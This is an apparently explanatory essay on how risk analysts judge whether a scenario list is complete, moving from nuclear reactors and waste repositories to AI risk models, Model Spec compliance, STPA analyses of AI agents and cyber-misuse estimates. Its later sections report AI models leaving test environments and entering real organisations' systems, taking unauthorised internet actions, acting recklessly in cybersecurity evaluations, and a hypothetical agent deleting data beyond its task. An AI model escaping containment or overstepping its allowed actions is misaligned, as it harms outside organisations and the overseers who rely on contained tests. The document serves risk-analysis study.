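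Exclusion is the best single explanation for what the analyses missed in the nuclear accidents. Analysts had not given electrical fires a probability, the required assessments did not cover tsunamis, and the method left out accidents at several reactors at once. Underestimation also contributed at Fukushima, where the plant's defences were designed for a smaller wave. Only the operators' confusion at Three Mile Island comes close to something the analysts had not imagined, and they had listed the initial leak that preceded it.

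None of these studies sorts a large sample of accidents into the three causes, so any ranking is uncertain. For routine incidents, the most common cause seems to be that a team overlooks something its colleagues already know. For the severe nuclear accidents, it seems to be that analysts know about a danger but leave it out of the calculation. Analysts can correct the first problem by checking their list against incident records, as Gilmore and Rowbottom did when they added four failures to theirs. To correct the second, they also need to record what they excluded and why.

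## When is a scenario set complete enough to decide on?

Regulators must decide whether to license a reactor or a waste repository even though its list of scenarios may be incomplete, so they need a working standard for when a list is good enough. In their 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study, Lewis and colleagues asked for reasonable assurance that nothing was missing that would change the total risk by a factor of two or more.

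The study team had left out many accident sequences as too improbable, after roughly estimating how many there were and how likely. The group had no reason to doubt that their combined probability was small, but had not checked it. For sequences that nobody had identified, the group looked at the three years since the study came out. Analysts had recalculated several known sequences in that time but found no new one that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Three years is a short time for such a search, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened the following year.

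A factor of two is also small compared with the other errors in the estimate. The study team gave its result an uncertainty factor of five, which the group thought too low. For an estimate of 5 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years, that factor gives a range from 1 to 25. If including the omitted scenarios doubled the estimate to 10, it would still be well inside that range. The omission would still matter, because leaving out a scenario always makes the estimate too low, while errors in the listed probabilities can go either way.

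A scenario list may also be good enough for one plant but not for another. The study team examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip, which cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed emergency shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this device in 1975, so a scenario that was minor at the first plant could be significant at those reactors. The group concluded that any such calculation is open to revision and wanted analysts to examine new sequences and precursors as they appeared, subject to peer review.

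### Known and unknown omissions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current guide to these problems is the 2017 revision of a document known as NUREG-1855. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that come from a lack of knowledge:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts express it as a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation.
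- Model uncertainty arises when there is no agreed way to represent something, such as how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Analysts try different assumptions to see whether the result changes.
- Completeness uncertainty comes from risks that the model leaves out.

Some of these omissions are known. A plant may have no model of earthquakes, or of accidents while the reactor is shut down. Its analysts may have left out fires caused by earthquakes because they expected them to add little to the risk. Analysts have no agreed method for modelling other effects, such as ageing equipment or the way a plant is organised.

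When a plant's operator asks the Commission to approve a change, a known omission from the risk model matters only if it could affect that decision. For example, a new rule for running the reactor at power doesn't require a model of accidents during shutdown. If the omission could affect the decision, the operator can add it to the model, change the request, or show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision.

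### Screening and bounding

Showing that a missing risk is small enough to ignore is called screening. Sometimes an analyst can safely do this without a calculation, as with avalanches at a desert plant. But Drouin and colleagues don't let analysts dismiss a hazard just because the plant meets the Commission's design requirements, since a calculation might still reveal a considerable risk.

If an analyst can't dismiss the hazard in this way, a bounding analysis may be enough. It combines a frequency at the upper limit of what is realistic with the worst credible outcome. Suppose that fires start in a cable room at most once in 10,000 years. The analyst assumes that every fire destroys all the equipment in the room and that the sprinklers never work. If losing this equipment leads to core damage at most one time in 2,000, the risk from the room is no more than

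$$10^{-4} \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per year}$$

These figures are only illustrative. One of the guide's criteria lets analysts screen out a room if its core damage frequency is below $10^{-7}$ per year and its frequency of a large early release of radioactivity is below $10^{-8}$ per year. The cable room meets the first condition, and it meets the second if no more than one core-damage accident in ten causes such a release. If the bound had been too high, the analyst could have replaced some pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones, for example by allowing for the chance that the sprinklers put out the fire.

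As in the filtering of an HHM, the discarded risks can add up. Two hundred rooms like this could together contribute $10^{-5}$ per year, as much as some assessments give for a whole reactor. The guide therefore also limits the combined contribution of all screened-out rooms to 5% of the core damage frequency from fires inside the plant. Tosoni and colleagues warn of a similar problem in nuclear waste studies, where an analyst could split one scenario into so many specific versions that each falls below the threshold.

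The guide defines a bound in terms of known outcomes, and it counts an outcome as credible if relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis. If the experts are wrong about what is credible, the true risk can exceed the bound. For example, an analyst who shared the assumptions behind Fukushima's defences would have set the bound using too small a tsunami.

### Protection against scenarios nobody has identified

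An analyst can't bound a risk that nobody knows about. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins. A tank built to withstand twice the expected pressure may survive a surge whose cause nobody foresaw. The guide also lists monitoring, feedback and corrective action as ways to deal with completeness uncertainty, so that people can discover omissions during operation and respond to them.

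The Commission's traditional approach also relies on defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any single layer. A reactor's containment building, for example, can hold back radioactive material whatever caused the core to melt.

Safety margins and extra layers of protection can protect against an unlisted scenario, but the regulator still doesn't know how much risk remains. Layers are much less effective if one event can disable several of them. Suppose a plant has three layers and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If an unlisted event disables all three one time in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often as the calculation suggests. The regulator therefore still has to ask what the layers have in common, and the answer may depend on the kind of scenario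 that nobody has identified.

### Catalogues for nuclear waste

Monitoring is of limited help for a nuclear waste repository, because the safety assessment may cover up to a million years and analysts have to consider scenarios that nobody alive today will be able to check. They usually begin with a catalogue of features, events and processes, the factors that describe the repository and affect how it changes. For example, groundwater composition is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and corrosion is a process.

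Experts usually compile the catalogue in workshops, then screen, categorise and verify the entries. Analysts next draw a diagram of how the factors affect one another. In Tosoni and colleagues' example, metal canisters of waste lie deep underground, surrounded by a protective material called the buffer. Groundwater changes how much water the buffer contains and therefore how strongly it swells. The swelling affects how easily water can pass through, which in turn affects groundwater flow. Someone who considered each factor separately would miss this loop.

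As with Kaplan's trees, analysts can then work forwards from the present state of the repository or backwards from the failure of a barrier.

A catalogue can still omit something important. An expert may think mainly of familiar factors, or drop an idea to agree with the rest of the group. Repeating the exercise with people from other disciplines helps, but Tosoni and colleagues doubt that better methods can improve the catalogue much. Analysts have to rely on the accumulated experience of researchers and practitioners.

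### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

No catalogue of factors or set of scenarios can include everything, so specialists in nuclear waste often aim for a "comprehensive" one instead. A comprehensive catalogue includes every factor that significantly influences the repository. Tosoni and colleagues reviewed 14 safety assessments from several countries and found that the meaning of "comprehensive" for a set of scenarios depended on how the analysts produced them.

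In ten of the assessments, experts chose a small number of scenarios, each a combination of assumptions. One scenario for Olkiluoto in Finland includes a growing hole in a canister, a path for radioactive material that opens after 1,000 years, an eroded buffer and brackish groundwater. Analysts who work this way call a set comprehensive if it is representative of what could happen. They check that the radiation stays below the legal limit in every scenario, but they can't say how likely the radiation is to exceed the limit or whether they need more scenarios.

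In the other four, the analysts gave the uncertain factors probability distributions and sampled many possible futures by computer. They consider a set comprehensive if the sample is large enough to estimate the radiation dose reliably. Sampling lets them calculate the probability of a breach, but a larger sample doesn't add a factor that is missing from the model.

In 2018, Tosoni and colleagues proposed that a comprehensive set should cover every scenario in which the repository misses a performance target, such as a minimum density for the buffer. They argue that analysts can ignore scenarios in which the repository meets all its targets, because no harm from radiation is expected in them.

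In one example, the pressure on a copper canister can take six values from 5 to 60 megapascals, and the target is that some copper remains. Higher pressure always leaves less copper, so the analyst simulates the highest value first and works downwards. At 40 megapascals some copper is left, so the three lower values must also be safe and don't need to be simulated.

This saves work without changing the verdict, provided the targets cover every way radioactive material could escape. If they miss one, the analyst would wrongly discard scenarios in which material escapes that way as safe. Tosoni and colleagues acknowledge that identifying all the targets for a real repository may be difficult, and that the effects may not always run in one direction as they do for the canister.

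### Enough to settle the verdict

A year later, Tosoni, Salo and colleagues proposed a more general definition in *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (2019). They call a set of scenarios comprehensive if the residual uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains about the risk estimate, is too small to change the conclusion about whether the repository is safe.

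*Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, a presentation of the same work, sets out the test. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest values the risk could have, $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, and compares them with the highest acceptable risk, $L$:

- If $p_{\max} < L$, the repository is safe and the set is comprehensive.
- If $p_{\min} > L$, the repository is unsafe and the set is also comprehensive.
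- If $L$ lies between them, the set is not comprehensive.

If the risk is between 1% and 4%, for example, the set is comprehensive for a limit of 5% but not for a limit of 3%.

The case study in *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2020) models a near-surface repository in Belgium using nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and cracks in the concrete. Each factor has two or three possible states, which gives 1,152 combinations. The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each state can depend on the states of other factors. For example, the concrete barriers are more likely to degrade quickly after a major earthquake.

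The method accepts a range of probabilities for each state instead of a single value. One assumption in the data gives a 36.9% chance of high water flow and another gives 13.6%, so the calculation allows every value in between. Computer simulations provide ranges for the chance that a combination of states leads to too high a radiation dose. An optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest overall probabilities that fit all these ranges.

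The presentation reports a range from 0.03% to 99%, which gives almost no information. A better way of choosing which combinations to simulate narrowed the range by 16.4%, to between 3.30% and 86%. According to the presentation, the remaining uncertainty is large and the set may not be comprehensive. But if the limit were 1%, the narrower range would be enough to reject the repository, because even its lower end is above the limit, while the wider range would not be enough to decide either way. The presentation emphasizes that this was not an actual safety assessment, so the numbers illustrate the method and are weak evidence about the real site.

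The definition is better than the two older meanings of "comprehensive" because it gives analysts a reason to stop. However, the range in the case study, like Colombo's partitions, covers only the factors the analysts entered. Leaving out a tenth factor that could cause a breach would not widen the range, so the bounds also have to allow for futures outside the list.

### How much can a list leave out?

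Suppose a company wants to build a landfill, and the authorities will approve it if the chance of a leak above the legal limit is at most 5% over its lifetime. The listed scenarios contribute 2%, which is the chance that one of them happens and causes such a leak. It is therefore already a share of all possible futures. Let $u$ be the probability that the future falls outside the list, and $q$ the unknown chance of a leak above the limit if it does. Then

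$$P(\text{breach}) = 0.02 + uq, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

so the probability of a breach lies between $0.02$ and $0.02 + u$.

| Probability of unlisted futures ($u$) | Lowest chance of a breach | Highest chance of a breach | Verdict for a limit of 5% | Highest $q$ that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | Safe enough | 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | Not settled | 60% |
| 20% | 2% | 22% | Not settled | 15% |

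If the probability $u$ of the unlisted futures is 3% or less, the authorities can approve the landfill without knowing anything about them. If $u is 5% or 20%, the authorities can't decide from the listed scenarios alone.

The company can then reduce $u$ by identifying more scenarios, although some of these may also cause breaches and raise the 2%. Or it can give the authorities a reason to believe that $q$ is low. Suppose a second lining under the landfill would contain nine in ten leaks, whatever their cause. Then $q$ would be at most 10%, and even if $u$ were 20%, the chance of a breach would be at most 4%. Defence in depth can therefore make an incomplete list good enough to decide on, as long as the unlisted scenarios don't also damage the second lining.

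Missing scenarios can overturn only a finding that a system is safe. If the listed scenarios had added up to a 6% chance of a breach, the landfill would fail the test for every value of $u$, because missing scenarios can only add to the total. An analyst who finds a system unsafe therefore doesn't need a nearly complete list, if the listed probabilities are right.

The hardest part is estimating $u$. The authorities would need a long record of incidents at similar sites to tell 1% from 5% with a Good-Turing estimate, and about 6,200 incidents to guarantee a typical error of one percentage point. Few landfills have such a record, so the authorities would probably have to rely on experts, who are likely to underestimate $u$.

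### Checking scenarios against a separate forecast

An analyst can avoid estimating $u$ if another source provides a probability distribution for the outcomes. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, use such a distribution to check the scenarios of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's staff prepare a baseline economic forecast and several alternative scenarios, such as a credit crunch, but don't say how likely each one is. Separately, forecasters estimate the probabilities of different rates of economic growth, usually without explaining what would cause each rate.

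Adrian and colleagues turn the baseline and each scenario into a distribution $p_j(y)$ for the growth rate $y$. They then look for weights $w_j$, adding up to 1, that bring the combination as close as possible to the separate forecast, which they call the reference distribution:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y) \approx \sum_j w_j \, p_j(y)$$

If no weights give a good match, the set of scenarios has a gap. For example, suppose the reference gives a 15% chance that the economy shrinks, but the most pessimistic scenario gives only 10%. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so the staff need to add a more pessimistic scenario.

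Adrian and colleagues found such a gap in the scenarios from December 2007, at the start of the financial crisis. The staff's seven alternatives to their baseline covered only a limited part of the risk of very low growth. The credit crunch scenario accounted for a meaningful part of this risk, but events in 2008 and 2009 suggested that the chance of a severe slump was even greater. The scenarios from December 2018 came much closer to covering the relevant risks.

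The check is only as reliable as the forecast used as the reference. In December 2007, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the chance that the economy would shrink at about 15%, while a survey of professional forecasters showed little risk of this. The two forecasts implied very different weights for the scenarios, so a set could pass the check against one and fail it against the other.

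Most analysts of severe accidents have no independent damage distribution to check their scenarios against. Statisticians have measured economic growth every quarter for decades, and the survey has collected probabilities for it since 1968, so forecasters can estimate how often growth falls sharply without listing every possible cause. But there have been only a few core melts, and there is no 10,000-year record of how a repository performs. Analysts usually derive the damage distribution for these systems from the scenarios themselves, so comparing it with the scenarios can't show whether any are missing.

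A reference is easier to find for common harms, such as road accidents or medication errors in hospitals, because there are plenty of records. Comparing a scenario list with the reference could show that the list underestimates how often serious injuries occur, but the analyst would still have to work out which scenarios were missing.

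## Does a general-purpose AI system have a success scenario?

An analyst studying a nuclear reactor can take most of the success scenario, $S_0$, from the plant's design documents and operating manuals. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such specification. Millions of people use the same model for unrelated purposes, from checking homework to running software, so no single course of events counts as everything going to plan.

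Developers don't design the model's behaviour part by part either, but train the model by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers to fit data. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers therefore lack a complete blueprint of its internal logic. An engineer can say what a valve is for and work out what happens if it sticks, but a developer can rarely do this for part of a model, which leaves little for FMEA to analyse.

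Someone therefore has to write $S_0$ separately, without knowing whether the trained model follows it. The model's developer, a company that uses it and a government could each write one, and each version would reveal different failures.

### A plan for one use

The most precise option is to describe a single use. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this for an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools. Their agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using tools to list events, change them and send emails. They require it to include only the essential details of an event in its emails, and to tell everyone attending promptly about a change.

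Negating these requirements gives two classes of failure: emails that reveal too much and changes that some people never hear about. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Every tool works, but the email clearly departs from the plan.

Doshi and colleagues also turned the requirements into formal rules and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules and found none with them. Like Colombo's partitions, this check is complete only for what the analysts entered.

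They deliberately chose a narrow agent because it is "difficult to articulate precise safety requirements" for a general-purpose one. A plan for one use also leaves out effects that span many uses. If 10,000 companies run agents on the same model and an update introduces a fault, all the agents may fail on the same day. Each company's plan covers only its own failure, not the combined effect.

### A developer's rules for its models

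Developers also publish general descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, companies that build applications direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 are similar documents.

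An analyst who takes such a document as $S_0$ can recognise a lie or a breached boundary in any use of the system, even an unplanned one. The document is partly meant to cover unplanned uses, since OpenAI wants its models to show good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

A developer can also measure how often a model departs from the document. In tests that predate the October revision, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and that the later GPT-5.4 Thinking did so 87% of the time. Many of the departures may be harmless because the tests also cover tone and personality, whereas no regulator would license a reactor that left normal operation in 13% of its tests. The percentages also describe test cases and may not match how often the models comply in everyday conversations.

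It isn't always clear what counts as a departure. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Two analysts could then disagree about whether a reply shows enough "care", and therefore about whether a scenario belongs on the list.

Looking only for departures from the Model Spec would also miss failures outside the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". If a thief copies the model, or a supervisor stops reading its warnings, the model may still have followed every rule.

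### Acceptable outcomes for society

A government could define success by results. Touzet and colleagues propose a system in which regulators compare developers' risk estimates with limits society has set in advance. An $S_0$ of this kind might require that AI cause no more than a certain number of deaths a year. This definition would count harm from criminals who use a model and harm that builds up across many companies, whether or not any model broke its developer's rules.

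However, like the definition "nobody gets hurt", it gives the analyst no sequence of events to follow, and a limit on deaths does not cover lost privacy. If many companies contribute to the harm, each can also leave the others to prevent it, as the water utility and the regulator did with the new chemical in the river.

### Six conditions for a coding agent

A company can get further by starting with a plan for one use and adding the people and systems around the model. Suppose a company that sells train tickets online asks an AI agent to correct a fault in its booking page. It writes six conditions for success, negates each one and thinks of an example. (This list is only an illustration, and it is certainly incomplete.)

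| Condition | Negation | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee asks for what the company wants | The employee asks for something else | The employee names the wrong page | People |
| 2. The agent can reach only the systems it needs | The agent can reach other systems | A test password also opens the customer database | Surrounding systems |
| 3. The agent does only what the task allows | The agent does something else | It deletes old bookings to make the page faster | Model |
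| 4. The new code works | The new code has a fault | The page charges some customers twice | Model |
| 5. A person checks the change before customers see it | Customers see an unchecked change | The reviewer approves it without reading it | People |
| 6. The company can undo any damage within an hour | Undoing the damage takes longer or is impossible | The latest backup is a month old | Surrounding systems |

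To get classes that don't overlap, the company can sort each failed task by the first condition that fails, as the clinic did with its vaccine deliveries.

Suppose the agent uses the test password to open the customer database and deletes old bookings. The reviewer approves the new code without reading it, and the latest backup is a month old. Conditions 2, 3, 5 and 6 have all failed, and the task goes into the class for condition 2. A manager who looks only at that class will change the password, but may not ask why the agent deleted the bookings.

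The last column shows where the failure in each class occurs. Only conditions 3 and 4 concern the model itself, so a document like the Model Spec would not cover the other four classes.

Readers can repeat the exercise for a system they know by listing the conditions in the order in which they must hold, negating each one, and finding at least one concrete way it could fail. The last step is to look for a harmful course of events in which every condition holds, because only this step can reveal a missing condition.

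### The test environments of 2026

Condition 2 failed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and find hidden information. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had entered the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth, from January 2026.

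The models ran without some of their usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do on their own. Anthropic writes that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". So $S_0$ included the condition that the test is isolated, and all four incidents belong to the class of scenarios in which that condition fails.

Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed an incident of the same class, in which models broke out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw. The remedies differ, because checking the connections beforehand would have revealed the open one in Anthropic's case but probably not the flaw in OpenAI's.

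This condition is easy to write after the incidents. For any event $E$, an analyst can add the condition that $E$ does not happen:

$$A = E^c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^c = E$$

The negation of $A$ then covers the event. This works for every event, so finding such a condition after an event is not evidence that the analyst would have written it before.

The isolation condition is a better example than most because both companies had intended to isolate the tests. They would probably have mentioned it to an analyst who asked them to describe a successful test. But neither company adequately checked whether the tests were isolated, and neither discovered the open connection until July 2026, about six months after the earliest known incident.

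A stricter check is whether the condition covers the next incident. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the Institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given this model internet access. Anyone who had learned only "the test is isolated" from the July report would therefore have missed this case.

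Condition 3, that the agent does only what the task allows, does cover it, but it is hard to know what the task allows. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions didn't say which systems the model could attack, so $S_0$ was missing a part that the model needed.

Condition 3 also changes the explanation of the earlier incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated features of the incidents in a simulation, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Sorting by the first failed condition would put the incidents under "isolation" and hide the models' recklessness.

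Anthropic tested its models for misaligned behaviour before releasing them, but writes that this testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. As with the frozen vials in the delivery van, the class of scenarios existed, but nobody had examined this part of it.

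### When success for the user harms others

Suppose the ticket company asks the agent to hide the button for cancelling a booking. The company wants the change, the agent makes it correctly, a person checks it, and the company could undo it in minutes. All six conditions hold, but customers lose money because they can't find the button.

Deliberate misuse has the same structure. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies who used the company's model until the company detected and stopped them. For the spies, the model was working properly when it did what they asked, like the gun in Ungvari's example.

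Let $U$ be the courses of events in which the user gets what they want, and $H$ those in which somebody else suffers harm. Successful misuse lies in $U \cap H$. Negating the user's success gives $U^c$, which contains none of it. To include misuse, the analyst has to define success as $U \cap H^c$, so that the failures are

$$(U \cap H^c)^c = U^c \cup H$$

The analyst now needs to describe $H$, usually by listing harms. When OpenAI published an earlier version of the Model Spec, it said that one section was "intended to be comprehensive" and to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. Misuse therefore entered this $S_0$ through a list that people had to think of, and any harm they left out was also missing from the failures.

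Omissions are more dangerous here than in a list of mechanical faults. A fault doesn't become more likely because the analyst missed it, but a criminal whose requests the model keeps refusing will look for one that the list doesn't cover. Touzet and colleagues describe threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually includes an adversary who intends to cause harm. As in AFD, the analyst asks how somebody could cause the harm, but a criminal may still think of something the analyst didn't.

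The model's behaviour alone may not show whether a scenario is misuse. A program that looks for weak passwords can help a company's security staff or a thief, and the model may write the same program for both. $S_0$ can distinguish these cases only if it includes whether the user has permission to search the network, just as the description of the water tank had to include the temperature. The model often has no reliable way to find out whether the user has that permission.

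### Starting from losses

STPA seems to avoid these difficulties, because analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, and draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if:

- nobody gives it;
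- somebody gives it;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send out secret code. In one resulting scenario, staff notice the theft but delay shutting down the agent because the company wants to finish an important project. No component has failed, so an FMEA could easily miss this scenario. But the paper assumes that an existing threat model has already supplied the 18 hazards. The analysis adds causes to those hazards but does not test whether the list is complete.

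Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent at an imaginary AI company based on public documents from real ones. They rejected HAZOP partly because it assumes a clear design intent. Starting from six losses and eight hazards, they examined seven commands and found 22 unsafe versions. These led to about 250 scenarios, which they grouped into 35 types. In one type, the safety staff correctly decide to stop the agent, but approval takes so long that the damage happens first.

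Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate the scenarios and another copy to group them. They describe the results as "candidates rather than a complete list" and expect other analysts to find different hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools of this type. The hazards it identifies include an unrecorded request to the model and a tampered description of the system that distorts the whole analysis.

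STPA still requires a description of success. Carlucci and colleagues obtain their safety constraints by inverting the hazards. For example, the hazard that safeguards don't match the model's abilities becomes the requirement that they do. Doshi and colleagues, who adapt STPA for their calendar agent, first ask what each stakeholder values and then invert the answers to find the losses. Even calling a command "too late" assumes there was a right time to give it.

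What STPA needs is a weaker description than Kaplan's trajectory. Let $K$ be the set of acceptable states. Success then means only that the system stays inside it:

$$x(t) \in K \quad \text{for all } t$$

A risk scenario begins when $x(t)$ leaves $K$. A general-purpose AI system can have a success scenario in this sense, because $x(t)$ can stay inside $K$ both when the system writes a poem and when it corrects a booking page. With this definition, however, the analyst can no longer follow $S_0$ from one step to the next. STPA partly makes up for this by giving the analyst a list of commands to go through.

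The choice of losses then determines what $K$ leaves out. Mylius lists only losses to the company, such as stolen intellectual property, lost revenue and a damaged reputation. Carlucci and colleagues do the same, though they acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, and they treat harm to society as a loss for a higher-level stakeholder. Misuse that hurts only outsiders would enter their analysis only through its effects on the company. Doshi and colleagues include outsiders, such as the other people at a meeting, but they analyze an agent with only three tools.

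Slow changes are hard to handle with either version of $S_0$ because they may have no obvious initiating event. Carlucci and colleagues give this as a reason for not using fault trees and event trees, and add functional resonance analysis, which examines how ordinary variations can combine. They describe a company where an agent's code gradually fills the shared codebase. The agent's habits then shape the tests and standards that people use to judge its later work, even though every change has passed review.

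An analyst can give such a change an initiating event by choosing a threshold. Suppose reviewers spend an average of 20 minutes on each change the agent submits in January and 2 minutes in December. If $K$ requires at least 10 minutes, the risk scenario begins on the day the average falls below 10, even though nothing unusual happens that day. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the number of changes the agent submits compared with the reviewers' capacity. These figures could reveal a slow departure if someone has already set a threshold for them.

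## How do AI risk models choose their scenarios, and how much do they cover?

People who build risk models for advanced AI usually start from lists of attackers and targets, an index of an AI system's features, a catalogue of risks that others have named, or a limit on acceptable harm. They rarely start from a success scenario. Most published figures concern cyberattacks, because there is more data on them than on other dangers from AI.

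### Filtering 560 combinations

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, it takes the options for each from existing sources. The attackers come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). The targets come from American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the kinds of attack from a study of real incidents. Together these give 560 combinations.

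Murray and colleagues choose from the combinations by favouring attacks that have been common and removing implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets. They also look for attacks in which AI could make a large difference, and include a few novel features for variety. Cybersecurity experts check the choices.

The next steps put numbers on each scenario. The expected damage per year is

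$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage if it does. Suppose 100 gangs make 20 attempts each, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs 200,000 dollars. The expected damage is 12 million dollars a year. If AI raises the first three factors to 120 gangs, 25 attempts and 4%, the damage doubles to 24 million. (These figures are only illustrative.)

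To estimate this increase, called uplift, experts look at problems from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI. They then estimate each factor for attackers whose AI can solve problems up to a given difficulty. A computer simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues make two incompatible claims about coverage. When comparing their method with safety cases, they say they designed it to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios". Elsewhere they say that nobody can or needs to model every scenario, and that their selection is biased towards historically common ones. The second description fits what they did. They defend the bias by saying that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but they don't estimate how small. Since the paper dates from December 2025, this defence applies only until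 about the end of 2026.

Murray and colleagues tested whether their expert review catches errors. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that the review catches wrong probabilities, but it doesn't test whether the review catches omissions. A similar test could remove a step or a whole scenario and see whether the expert notices. The non-mechanics who judged why a car wouldn't start mostly failed to notice such gaps.

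### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and produce nine scenarios. They first group the infrastructure sectors into four types of target. Pairing these with five levels of attacker gives 20 combinations, and the nine scenarios fall into five of them.

| Attacker | Rich in money or data | Of interest to spies | Critical infrastructure | Transport and emergency services |
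|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | – | – | – |
| OC2 | Data theft; sale of stolen access | – | – | – |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | – | – | – |
| OC4 | – | – | Sabotage of a small facility; sabotage of a large facility | – |
| OC5 | – | Espionage | – | – |

Some cells are empty for good reason. Hobbyists, for example, can seldom attack a power plant. Other gaps are harder to justify. The most capable states appear only as spies, although they could presumably also sabotage a power grid, and no scenario involves an attack on transport or emergency services. The selection rules give reasons why a combination might be dropped, but no estimate of the risk omitted with it.

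In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in the two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so we can't infer from these results what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

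The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, but this may be partly an artefact of how the uplift was estimated. Human experts estimated it for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, all versions of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional backgrounds. Their answers included the argument that current AI tools could slow skilled attackers down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average even where they estimated little change. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

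They say what the nine models omit. Some attacks don't yet happen, such as amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. For these, $N$ and $A$ are zero without AI, so there is nothing to multiply, and an expert would have to invent the new values. They think entirely new kinds of attack need a different approach. The models also measure harm only in dollars, although a cyberattack on critical infrastructure can kill people.

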